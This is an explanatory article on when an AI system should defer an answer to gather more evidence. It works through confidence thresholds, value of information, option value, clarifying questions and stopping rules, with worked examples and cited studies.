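# Deferring Judgment: When an AI System Should Wait for More Evidence Before It Answers

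## What it means for a system to defer judgment

To defer judgment is to put off answering a question while gathering evidence that could change the answer, intending to return to it later. A judge tells jurors not to decide whether a defendant is guilty until they have heard all the evidence, and a doctor orders a blood test before naming a disease. AI systems face the same choice when asked a question they cannot yet settle. Many of these systems run on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model can produce a fluent answer whether or not it has grounds for one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one such model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

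The model could have output "I don't know", and a system with a search tool could have looked for a source first. Decision theory and statistics help assess whether looking is worth the delay, because they quantify the harm from waiting and from error. The question is also philosophical, and the debate about withholding belief goes back to ancient Greece.

### Five responses to one question

Suppose oil has spilled at a harbour terminal, and at noon a newspaper editor asks an AI system whether a failed valve caused the spill. The system has found two witness accounts and a photograph, which suggest that it did, but not strongly. Investigators will publish their report at nine the next morning. The system has at least five options.

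- It can give a flat answer: a valve failed. The editor gets one claim and no sign of doubt.
- It can give a hedged answer: probably a valve, at about 60%. This is still an answer, with the uncertainty attached.
- It can abstain: it does not know what caused the spill. Abstention gives no answer and carries no commitment to return to the question.
- It can hand the question over, for instance by forwarding it to the terminal's safety engineer. After a handover, a person or another system has the question and answers it.
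- It can defer: it does not know yet, it will read the investigators' report at nine, and it will reply by ten.

Abstention and deferral may seem equally useless to an editor who needs a yes or no by one o'clock. But a system that deferred still has work to do on the question the next morning, unlike one that abstained.

Refusal is different from deferring judgment. A system refuses when answering would be harmful or against its rules, and it may already know the answer. Someone who asks how to sabotage the valve should get a refusal, whatever is in tomorrow's report. Researchers often group refusal with abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and counts both expressions of uncertainty and refusals over potential harm as forms of it. In its framework, a designer scores whether the query is answerable,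 how confident the model is in its response, and whether query and response fit human values. A zero on any of these makes the system abstain fully. That is a sensible design for a single check on what reaches the user. It is less useful for deciding when to wait, because new evidence can raise answerability and confidence but does little for a request that is harmful whatever the facts are.

### Two meanings of "defer"

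"Defer" can mean to postpone, as people do with a payment, or to yield, as a junior doctor does to a consultant. Machine learning mostly uses the word in the second sense, and an influential source for it is *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017). In that paper, a model either makes a prediction or outputs PASS, which leaves the case to an outside decision-maker, such as a judge or a doctor. The paper contrasts this method, "learning to defer", with rejection learning, in which the model receives the same fixed penalty every time it declines to predict. Under learning to defer, the penalty for a PASS depends on how well the decision-maker does. If the doctor is even worse than the model at spotting an unpigmented melanoma, the model should predict even when it is uncertain. The doctor may run further tests after a PASS, but the model makes no later prediction on the case.

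From here on, "deferral" means postponing and "handover" means yielding to someone else, whatever terms a paper uses. The two can be hard to tell apart. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), which sets out rules for people working alongside AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with software tools), describes cases of both. In one, an agent meets conflicting evidence and declares an abstention with a category such as insufficient evidence. This is a handover, because the coordinating software then escalates the matter to a suitable person. In another, a support agent finds that a customer has two active orders but has mentioned cancelling only one. The agent asks a human colleague a question with a few set options, waits for a fixed time and then finishes the task itself. This is deferral, because the agent keeps the task and the colleague's reply is the evidence it was waiting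 for.

### What a complete deferral contains

"I'll get back to you" defers judgment but gives the editor little to act on. A complete deferral states what is missing, what would settle the question, what the system will do next, when it will return, and its best estimate in the meantime. In the harbour case, the missing fact is the condition of the valve just before the spill. An inspection of the valve would settle the question, and the investigators' report should include one. The system will read the report at nine and reply by ten. Until then, it estimates a 60% chance that the valve explanation is correct.

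Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call for several of these parts under the name "informed abstention". They write about agents that edit records or move money, where a wrong guess may be impossible to undo. The pause they propose blocks the agent's next action and specifies the condition that is not yet met. The agent then asks the user a question, runs one limited check, or hands the task to a person. It keeps the task in the first two cases, so most of what they describe is deferral in the postponing sense. In one of their examples, a user tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus". To make the pause useful, the agent asks which Sarah, how much and for what reason, and restates what it will do once it has the answers. A general request for more information would leave the user to work out what the agent needs.

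Models differ a good deal in how often they name the unmet condition when they stop. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian ran seven models through 120 simulated tasks in which the agent lacked something it needed. With no special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B named the unmet condition in 49.2% of its stops and Claude Opus 4.6 in 95.6%. Another language model judged the stops, so these figures are estimates, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few marginal calls.

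A chatbot can promise to return with an answer at ten, but if it runs only when a user writes to it, it cannot do so unless other software starts it again. The interim estimate matters because the people who asked usually have to act before the answer arrives. The editor has a page to fill, and the terminal's staff have to decide whether to shut its other valves. In the case of the two orders, CHAP gives the agent a default to use if the colleague does not reply in time, which serves the same purpose for an action as the estimate does for an answer. Recording the estimate also lets the editor see afterwards whether the wait changed anything.

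### Three kinds of open question

An open question is one that the available evidence does not settle. Whether to defer depends heavily on why it is open.

Some open questions, including the harbour question, could be settled by evidence that the system can obtain by searching, calculating, running a test or waiting. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and somebody must then declare the outcome, produce many more. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes AI agents that had to answer YES or NO to every such question, even when they had correctly identified that their evidence contained only forecasts and no observed outcome. When all the agents agreed, the system settled the market without human review, even if they were all guessing. An option to wait for the outcome would have suited these cases better than either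 answer.

Other questions are ones the system can't answer but somebody else can. It can't learn from the payroll records which Sarah the user meant, or whether the user approves of the payment. The system can ask and wait for the answer, or it can hand the question over to someone who can settle it.

Some questions can't be settled now, for example because the records have burned or because people disagree about what would count as evidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, expect that some questions will stay unanswerable even with web search and larger models. W. K. Clifford and William James took opposite sides on whether anyone may believe an answer without proof in such a case. Deferring here implies that better evidence will come, which the system has no reason to expect. It does better to abstain,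 or to give a hedged estimate and explain why no better one is coming.

It is often hard to tell in advance whether more evidence would make a question answerable. A topic may be missing from a system's own documents but easy to find elsewhere. *PassiveQA* (2026), a question-answering design with abstention as one of its three actions, therefore has the system tell the user whether the topic is absent from its knowledge base, or present but lacking a detail that the user could not supply either. Sometimes only a search can show that a question is hopeless. The system in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) retrieves documents in rounds, up to a fixed maximum. If key parts of the question still lack support at that point and the latest documents have mostly not helped, it abstains, which is a proper way for a deferral to end.

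### Suspension of judgment

Someone who has considered a claim and neither believes nor disbelieves it has suspended judgment. The ancient Greek sceptics called this *epochê*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* describes it as a third attitude to how things seem, beside assent and rejection. The sceptics kept inquiring while they suspended judgment (*skepsis* means investigation). Opponents objected that nobody can act without beliefs, and the sceptics replied that they went by what was plausible or by how things appeared. An interim estimate plays roughly the same role in a deferral. Jane Friedman's *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) also ties suspension to inquiry: a person suspends judgment on a question if and only if she is inquiring into it, at least in the weak sense of having it on her agenda. Lacking a belief is not enough, since rocks lack beliefs too.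 Friedman's *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (2024) compares suspending to putting the question on a "to-answer list". Matthew McGrath's *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?* holds instead that to suspend is to postpone judging until some condition is met, and that a person can do this without any curiosity. McGrath imagines someone who expects decisive evidence next week and makes himself incurious until then, for fear of jumping to a conclusion. Friedman replies that a person with no interest left in the question has dropped it and is no longer suspending. The disagreement matters little for deferral, because a complete deferral both holds back the answer until a condition is met and keeps the question on the list.

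### The confidence threshold

The 60% in the harbour example is a probability, which here means a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. At 0.6, the system is as confident in the valve explanation as it would be of drawing a red ball from an urn with 60 red balls in 100. The expected score of a response is the average of the scores it could earn, each weighted by the probability of earning it.

Now let a right answer earn 1 point, silence 0, and a wrong answer −L, where L is the penalty for a mistake. A system with confidence p that answers will earn 1 with probability p and lose L with probability 1 − p:

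expected score of answering = p − L(1 − p)

Silence earns 0 for certain. So answering is better when p − L(1 − p) is above 0, that is, when p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L)

The confidence threshold is the level of confidence above which a system should answer instead of deferring. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and no answer scores 0, the threshold is 3/4, so the system should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so deferring is better. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the threshold drops to 50%, and answering at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.2. A penalty of 9 points raises the threshold to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, and guessing is never worse than giving no answer.

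The 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues gives an equivalent scoring scheme that is easier to grasp. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and abstaining always scores t, so answering has the higher expected score when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The two schemes therefore rank every choice the same way when the penalty L for a wrong answer equals t/(1 − t), or equivalently t = L/(1 + L). (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later article.) Test designers can state the threshold in their instructions, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses it in training.

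The algebra does not determine L. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's guidance for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Every positive L fits that ranking, so the threshold could be 1% or 99%. The size of the penalty has to depend on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the load limit of a lift. Even for the lift, a figure that is too high is worse than one that is too low, but a single L penalizes both errors equally.

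The rule also assumes that the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right: of the claims it makes at 80%, 80% are true. The usual illustration, which *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* credits to the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather model that forecasts a 30% chance of rain and sees rain on 30% of those days. If a system reports 80% confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time, then with L = 3 it clears the threshold, answers, and loses an average of 0.6 points a question. Even a calibrated system can be uninformative. A forecaster who quotes the yearly average every morning can be perfectly calibrated and still no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. A system can also be calibrated without stating a number. Kalai and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, use the term "behavioral calibration"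 for a model that answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and otherwise outputs "I don't know", whatever the threshold.

### Waiting as an action

The threshold compares answering with silence. Deferral is a third option, and decision theory treats it as an action like any other because waiting has consequences too. While the system waits for the report, the editor may miss the deadline, the search uses computing time, and oil may keep leaking through an open valve. The system has to weigh these losses against the chance of a better answer later. McGrath suggests assessing suspension of judgment in much the same way, by comparing how likely a person is to reach knowledge if she suspends judgment with how likely she is to reach it if she decides now.

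Suppose, for simplicity, that the investigators' report is certain to settle the cause of the spill and that waiting for it lowers the score by c points. Deferring then has an expected score of 1 − c. With L = 3 and 60% confidence, answering now has an expected score of −0.6 and silence scores 0, so the system should wait if c is less than 1. Waiting can be better even when the system is confident enough to answer. At 90% confidence, it is above the 75% threshold and answering now has an expected score of 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, but it should still wait if c is less than 0.4.

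## What waiting for evidence is worth

The investigators' report in the harbour example was certain to settle the question. Most evidence is less reliable: a search may return an outdated page, and a witness may misremember. Decision theory can still put a number on such evidence before anyone has seen it. That number is the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after seeing a piece of evidence instead of before:

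value of information = expected score of the best choice after the evidence − expected score of the best choice now

Nobody knows in advance what the evidence will show, so the first term is an average. The calculation takes each possible result, finds the best choice given that result, and weights its expected score by the probability of the result. With a for a choice, e for a result, U for the score and E for an expected value, the formula is:

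VoI = Σ P(e) × max E[U(a) | e] − max E[U(a)]

The sum runs over the possible results, and each "max" picks the choice a with the highest expected score. A system should wait if this value is greater than the loss from getting the evidence plus the loss from the delay. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) credits the concept to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book on statistical decisions and to a 1966 article by Ronald Howard.

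Perfect information is evidence that is always correct. Lecture notes from *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, compare its source to a clairvoyant. The value of perfect information is an upper limit, because no real evidence about the same question can be worth more. In the harbour example, the limit was 1 point at 60% confidence and 0.4 points at 90%. If waiting loses more points than the limit, it isn't worthwhile, however good the actual evidence is.

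### One test of a doubtful claim

Suppose a claim is 70% likely to be true. A right answer scores 1, silence 0 and a wrong answer −3, so the confidence threshold is 75%. Calling the claim true has an expected score of 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, and calling it false has an expected score of 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8, so the best choice now is silence.

The system can also run one test, which is right 90% of the time whether the claim is true or false. That gives four possible outcomes:

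| | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 63% | 3% | 66% |
| Negative result | 7% | 27% | 34% |

After a positive result, the claim is true with probability 0.63/0.66, or about 95%, and the system should call it true. These cases add 0.63 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.54 to the expected score. After a negative result, the claim is false with probability 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, which is just enough for the system to call it false. These cases add 0.27 − 3 × 0.07 = 0.06. The expected score from testing first is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60. Since silence scores 0, the test is worth 0.60, and the system should defer if running the test and waiting for it would lower the score by less than that.

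Nearly all of the value comes from the positive result, because a negative result has to outweigh the initial 70% confidence that the claim is true before it can support an answer. If the test were right 80% of the time, a negative result would leave the system only 63% confident that the claim is false, and the system would stay silent. All of the test's value, 0.38, would then come from the positive result.

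### Evidence that would not change the choice

Evidence has no value if the system would make the same choice whatever the result. Suppose the test is right only 55% of the time. A positive result raises confidence in the claim from 70% to 74%, and a negative one lowers it to about 66%. Both are below the 75% threshold for answering, so the system stays silent either way, and even a short delay for the test is a waste. The test has value only if its accuracy exceeds 56.25%, because a positive result then lifts confidence above the threshold.

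A system that is 99% confident that the claim is true also has no reason to run the 90% test. A negative result would lower its confidence to about 92%, so it would still call the claim true.

Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to wait. At 50% confidence a system is as uncertain as it can be about a yes-or-no claim, and a test that is right 70% of the time would teach it something. But each result would leave it 70% confident in one answer or the other, short of the threshold. A method that looks for the largest reduction in uncertainty would run this test, while one that calculates the value of information would not. (Several such tests together may still reach the threshold, even though one cannot.)

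### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a four-step proof that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected score. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, restates the theorem as advice to look before you leap if looking is free.

1. Take the choice that is best now. In the example above, it is silence.
2. Its expected score now equals the average of its expected scores after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Looking at the evidence and then making this choice anyway is worth exactly as much as making it now.
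3. After any result, the agent can still make this choice. The best choice given that result therefore scores at least as well.
4. Averaged over all the results, choosing after looking scores at least as well as choosing now. It scores better if some possible result would make a different choice better.

Ahmed and Salow compare waiting for evidence to setting taxes state by state. Suppose a government picks the single national tax scheme that leaves people with the most total income. If it instead gives each state the scheme that leaves that state's residents with the most income, the national total cannot fall, because every state could still use the national scheme.

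The theorem is about averages, so a particular piece of evidence can still mislead. Running the 90% test is the better decision even though the system then answers every time and, on one answer in ten, loses 3 points it would have kept by not answering.

Before Good, the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the result in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s, and L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954, as Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies another precursor, a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. Graves showed in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that the result also holds for evidence that makes nothing certain, such as a glimpse in poor light.

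Skyrms also spells out what the proof assumes. The agent maximizes expected utility in Savage's sense, where a choice and the state of the world together fix the outcome. Gathering the evidence changes neither the state of the world nor the choices on offer. Skyrms's example of a test that breaks this assumption is lighting a match to check that it is dry, which uses up the match. Finally, the agent is certain that it will update by conditionalization and then make the best choice given its new confidence. Conditionalization means that, after seeing a result, the agent adopts the confidence it previously had in the claim given that result, as in the step from 70% to 95% above.

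### When looking first is a mistake

The most common exception is evidence that requires giving something up. By Good's theorem, the value of information is never below zero, but it can still be less than what is given up to get it. The 90% test, for example, is not worth a deduction of 0.70 points. Ahmed and Salow also count time and lost opportunities, so even a quick search can take too long for an editor about to miss a deadline.

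Free evidence can also do harm if the system misreads it. Suppose a system treats the test as 90% accurate when it is really 55% accurate. It will answer with whatever result it gets, and its expected score will be 0.55 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.80, compared with 0 for not answering. A designer who knows that a system overestimates a source this much should withhold the source until they have fixed the error.

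Ahmed and Salow argue that even an agent that updates perfectly can lose money by looking at new evidence. They describe an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the direction to three neighbouring positions, with the true one in the middle. For 60 cents each, the agent can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd and another that pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, the agent buys neither, because both are bad value. Suppose it looks when the hand is at 53. Positions 52, 53 and 54 remain possible, and two of the three are even, so the agent buys the bet on even and loses. The same happens wherever the hand points. The example works only if the agent cannot tell exactly which three positions its evidence leaves open, because otherwise it would pick the middle one. Some philosophers deny that an agent can be unsure in this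 way about its own evidence. Ahmed and Salow reply that if the theorem depends on a disputed account of perception, it is not the platitude it seems to be.

Another exception concerns agents with imprecise probabilities, which can only give some claims a range of probabilities, say 10% to 90%. Suppose such an agent can bet on a fair coin that has already landed out of sight. Heads wins 3 points and tails loses 2, so the bet is worth 0.5 points on average. A free report will reveal whether the coin "matches" an unrelated claim with that range, meaning heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. If they match, the coin is heads exactly when the claim is true, so the agent's confidence in heads spreads from 50% to the whole range from 10% to 90%. A mismatch spreads it over the same range. An agent that judges a bet by its worst case now values this one at 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.5 and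 turns it down. It would have done better to bet without reading the report. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision theories. They prefer theories that allow an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require the agent to avoid it.

Other people can also react to what an agent learns. Suppose two shipowners know that one of their ships will sink, but not which, and plan to sign an agreement to share the loss. If they learn from a free report which ship it is before they sign, the owner of the safe ship has no reason to sign. Both may therefore prefer, in advance, not to get the report. When an AI system asks a company for its maintenance records, the request may warn the company that someone is investigating.

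Skyrms describes a stranger case based on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if an experimenter predicted that the subject would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the subject would take both. Evidential decision theory rates a choice by how good it would be to learn that one had made it, and it recommends taking only the opaque box. In Skyrms's case, the experimenter also offers a free look inside the opaque box, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. A subject who follows the theory expects to take both boxes after looking, whatever is inside. Taking both would be a sign that the opaque box is empty, so the subject refuses to look. Good's proof does not apply to this subject because it uses Savage's theory, which does not treat a choice as evidence about the state of the world.

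### Irreversible choices

The editor can correct an online story the next morning but cannot recall a printed front page. Waiting for the investigators' report is worth more for the printed page, because the editor can't use the report's findings to change it after printing.

Economists call the value of keeping such a chance "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced it to environmental economics in 1974 under the name "quasi-option value", as did Claude Henry. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision to commit to an irreversible action. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the basic model. An owner can develop a tract of land now or leave it alone for one period. Development is irreversible, but if she waits, she can decide again when she knows what development and preservation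 are each worth. An analyst who ignores this later knowledge credits her with the larger of the two uses' average benefits. But she will be able to pick whichever use turns out to be worth more, and the average benefit of choosing this way is at least as large as the analyst's figure. The difference is the option value. It has the same form as the value of information, and leaving it out makes development look better than it is.

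Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar result for business investment in a 1994 book. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for $100 this year. From next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now brings in an expected $1,100 in present value, for a profit of $100, so the usual rule is to build. If the owner waits a year and the price rises, the factory will be worth $1,650 and the profit will be $650. If the price falls, she won't build and will lose nothing. The expected profit from waiting is therefore $325 next year, or about $295 in present value, almost three times the profit from building now. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) found that under reasonable assumptions it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

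Fisher shows that the environmental and business versions are mathematically equivalent. The option to postpone and what the owner learns by waiting each have value only because of the other.

The argument applies directly to an AI agent that is about to send money or delete a file, but much less to an answer the system can take back. If the system in the worked example could publish an answer now and correct it once the test result came back, and only the corrected answer counted, it would gain nothing by waiting.

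Irreversibility can also be a reason to act at once. Staff at the harbour terminal can reopen a valve they closed unnecessarily, but they can't undo a spill, so they should shut the other valves before the report comes out, even if the editor should wait for it.

### Clarifying questions as evidence

A user's reply is also evidence, and getting it mainly takes the user's time. A payroll agent unsure which Sarah should get a bonus can interrupt someone to ask, or it can guess and risk paying the wrong person. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) analyses this choice using expected regret, usually defined as the average difference in value between the best choice now and the choice that full knowledge would recommend. Defined this way, expected regret equals the value of perfect information.

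Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built the formula into an AI agent. A language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible replies, updates the probabilities after each one, and estimates how much asking would improve its final choice. The agent asks the question with the highest value minus cost, and acts when no question's value exceeds its cost.

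Dong and colleagues compared this agent with others that asked a fixed number of questions or asked until their confidence reached a set level. The tasks were guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. Without any tuning, the agent matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It also took the stakes into account. When each question deducted 0.05 points and a correct diagnosis earned 10, it kept asking for several rounds longer than the confidence rule did.

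It did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In a game that mixed animals with diseases, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, an agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty should, on average, do at least as well as one that never asks, so the negative score suggests that the model overestimated how much the replies would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

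Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed a similar method, REVOIR, which also accounts for the possibility that users may correct the assistant after it acts. On ambiguous questions with GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many. In a simulated kitchen, where the agent had to cook for users with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences. An agent that always asked satisfied about as many but needed 11 times as many questions. When the model also saw examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions.

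The option-value argument predicts that asking first is worth less when the user can easily correct a mistake. REVOIR fit this prediction in a test with a small Llama model, where allowing corrections reduced its total number of questions and corrections but increased the total for every other method. More reasoning did not replace calculating the value of a question. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and its answers improved little. Language models simulated the users in these experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how much real people mind being asked.

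### Deciding whether to search again

*BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to document search. It controls a system that retrieves passages for a language model to answer from. After each search, the model rates how well the passages support an answer, how much they conflict and how much information is still missing. If the passages conflict badly or look unreliable, the system discards the weak ones and searches for replacements. Otherwise, it estimates the probability that the model would now answer correctly, and answers if this is at least 50%.

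If it is lower, the system estimates the probability that one more search would make the question answerable. It searches again only if that probability is at least 10% and it has budget left, rewording the query first if the last search found little new. Otherwise, it gives its best answer or abstains.

The 10% rule is a simplified value-of-information calculation. If making a question answerable is worth G points, a search with a 10% chance of doing so is worth about 0.1 × G, so the rule in effect sets the expected gain needed to justify a search at a tenth of G. A designer would need a lower threshold for questions where an answer matters more. When the system has no fitted estimate, it uses preset probabilities of 59% for the first search, 7.3% for the second and 5% after that. With those values, the system can run a second search only to replace bad passages.

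Pu tested BELIEFRAG on six sets of 100 questions with the model gpt-oss-120b and scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many words an answer shares with the correct one. BELIEFRAG averaged 0.572 and processed 39% less text than a system that always followed a fixed schedule of several searches, which averaged 0.555. With a second model, Qwen3-32B, BELIEFRAG scored 0.552 against 0.523 and processed 35% less text. The reduction in text is large with both models, but the gain in F1 is small for sets of this size, and with gpt-oss-120b the fixed schedule scored higher on two of the six sets.

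On one of those two, the trivia set TriviaQA, the model with no search scored highest, at 0.766, compared with 0.716 for BELIEFRAG and 0.681 for a single search. The retrieved passages made the answers worse, which can happen when a system misreads its evidence.

Replacing weak passages helped BELIEFRAG considerably. On questions that require several facts, accuracy fell from 68% to 63% when the system could discard weak passages but not search for new ones. Its estimate of whether it could already answer the question also helped. When Pu swapped these estimates between comparable cases, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 65% and the average number of searches rose from 1.48 to 1.81.

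The estimated chance of a correct answer can pass 50% without any useful new evidence. One question was which English group included a drummer signed by the record label Private Music. The first search found a passage naming Ringo Starr, and the estimate was 49%. The second search found three irrelevant passages, but the estimate rose to 53%. The system correctly answered "The Beatles", but the link from Starr to the band came from the model's memory.

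Misleading evidence was a harder test. When Pu supplied passages that supported a false answer, BELIEFRAG gave that answer 25% of the time, compared with 35–41% for the other systems, and found the true answer only 30% of the time. Its estimates were also worse at separating answerable from unanswerable cases when the passages came from web snippets instead of Wikipedia. Their score fell from 0.775 to 0.651, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

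## When to stop gathering evidence

A system that has seen one test result can answer, stay silent, or run another test. A stopping rule determines which it does after each piece of evidence. The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* traces the theory to Abraham Wald's work on statistical tests in the 1940s and gives some everyday cases. Someone selling a house receives one offer a day and pays living costs while waiting for a better one. A publisher pays for each round of proofreading and must decide when to print the manuscript, since each remaining misprint will also cost money. In all these cases, the decision to stop can depend only on what has happened so far.

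### A second test

This example returns to the 70% claim, with a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer. The system has run the 90% test once and can run it again for a deduction of 0.05 points. The example assumes that the second run is as accurate as the first and that the two runs' errors are independent.

| First result | Confidence now | Score if it answers now | Average score with a second test, before its cost | Gain |
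|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95% true | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Negative | 79% false | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

(The gains are rounded after subtracting.)

After a positive result, the system should stop, because a second result would add only 0.03 points on average, less than the 0.05-point penalty for getting it. If the second result were also positive, it would only confirm the answer the system was about to give. The whole gain comes from the 14% chance that the second result is negative, which would bring the system's confidence back to 70%, where staying silent is better than answering by 0.2 points.

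After a negative result, the system should run the test again. A second negative result would make it 97% confident that the claim is false, while a positive one would bring it back to 70%, and it would not answer.

If the first test also lowers the score by 0.05, this plan scores 0.70 on average after deductions. Always stopping after one test scores 0.55, and always running two scores 0.68. The plan does better than both because it runs the second test only when the first result makes it worthwhile, which is about a third of the time.

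New evidence helps less when it isn't independent of the evidence the system already has. If a search returns an outdated page, running the same search again will probably return the same page, which adds nothing.

### Working backward

The advice to stop after a positive result holds only if the second test is the last one available. Suppose the system can run a third test, which also deducts 0.05 from the score. If the second result is negative, the system is back at 70%, where one more test is worth 0.60, or 0.55 after the deduction. There is a 14% chance of getting there, so the third test adds about 0.075 to the value of continuing. Continuing now scores an average of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for stopping, so the system should run the second test.

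A rule that looks only one step ahead would miss this. The online notes *Optimal stopping* give the full benefit of continuing as the benefit of one more step plus the expected benefit of any further steps worth taking. Here the second test loses about 0.02 by itself, but the chance to use the third adds 0.075, for a net benefit of about 0.05.

To include every later step, the calculation starts at the end. With no tests left, the system simply makes the best choice for its current confidence. Knowing what each level of confidence is worth at that point, it can work out whether to run the last test, then the one before it, and so on back to the present. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses this reasoning in one line:

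V(p) = max { S(p), E[V(p′)] − c }

- p is the system's current confidence that the claim is true.
- V(p) is the expected score from here on if the system makes the best choice at every step.
- S(p) is the best expected score from stopping now. With a penalty of L for a wrong answer, it is the highest of p − L(1 − p) for calling the claim true, (1 − p) − Lp for calling it false, and 0 for silence.
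- c is the cost of one more piece of evidence, including the loss from the delay.
- p′ is the system's confidence after it sees that evidence. The system does not know p′ yet, so E averages over the possible results.

V is on both sides of the equation because the system will face the same kind of choice again after the next result. If the number of tests is limited, V also depends on how many are left. If there is no limit, a computer can start with a guess for V, put it into the right-hand side to get a better one, and repeat until the values settle.

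Suppose the system can run the 90% test as many times as it likes, with 0.05 points deducted per run. Solving the equation shows that it should keep testing until positive results outnumber negative ones by two, or negative results outnumber positive ones by three. It is then 99.5% confident that the claim is true, or 99.7% confident that it is false. It averages 0.84 points after the deductions. Both confidence levels are far above the 75% threshold because each run deducts so little that more evidence is worth getting even when the system could already answer.

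The two stopping levels move closer together as the penalty for gathering evidence rises. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, a lecture in an online economics course, describes a decision-maker choosing between two explanations of some data. The penalty is 25 for a wrong choice and 1.25 for each observation. The best rule is to stop when confidence in the first explanation falls below 25.6% or rises above 79.4%. In 500 simulated runs in which the second explanation was true, the decision-maker took 2.82 observations on average and chose correctly 80% of the time. Doubling the penalty per observation led to fewer observations and more mistakes. At a penalty of 12.5 per observation, it is best to decide at once, because even a coin toss between the explanations loses only 12.5 on average.

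An agent that keeps searching after judging its results useless does not follow the equation, because it incurs c for evidence that will hardly change p.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test came before the Bellman equation and, unlike it, doesn't require a starting probability or a score for every outcome. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes the test's origin. During the Second World War, the US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. The standard method was to fix a number of paired firings in advance, say 1,000, and count how often each design won. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer would often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician W. Allen Wallis could not fully work out when to stop early, so they took the problem to Wald.

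Wald's test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis explains the evidence than the other. For a claim that is either true or false, and results e₁, e₂ and so on, it is:

Λ = [P(e₁ | true) × P(e₂ | true) × …] / [P(e₁ | false) × P(e₂ | false) × …]

The ratio starts at 1. With the 90% test, each positive result multiplies it by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each negative result divides it by 9. The tester calls the claim true if the ratio reaches an upper boundary A, calls it false if the ratio reaches a lower boundary B, and otherwise takes another observation.

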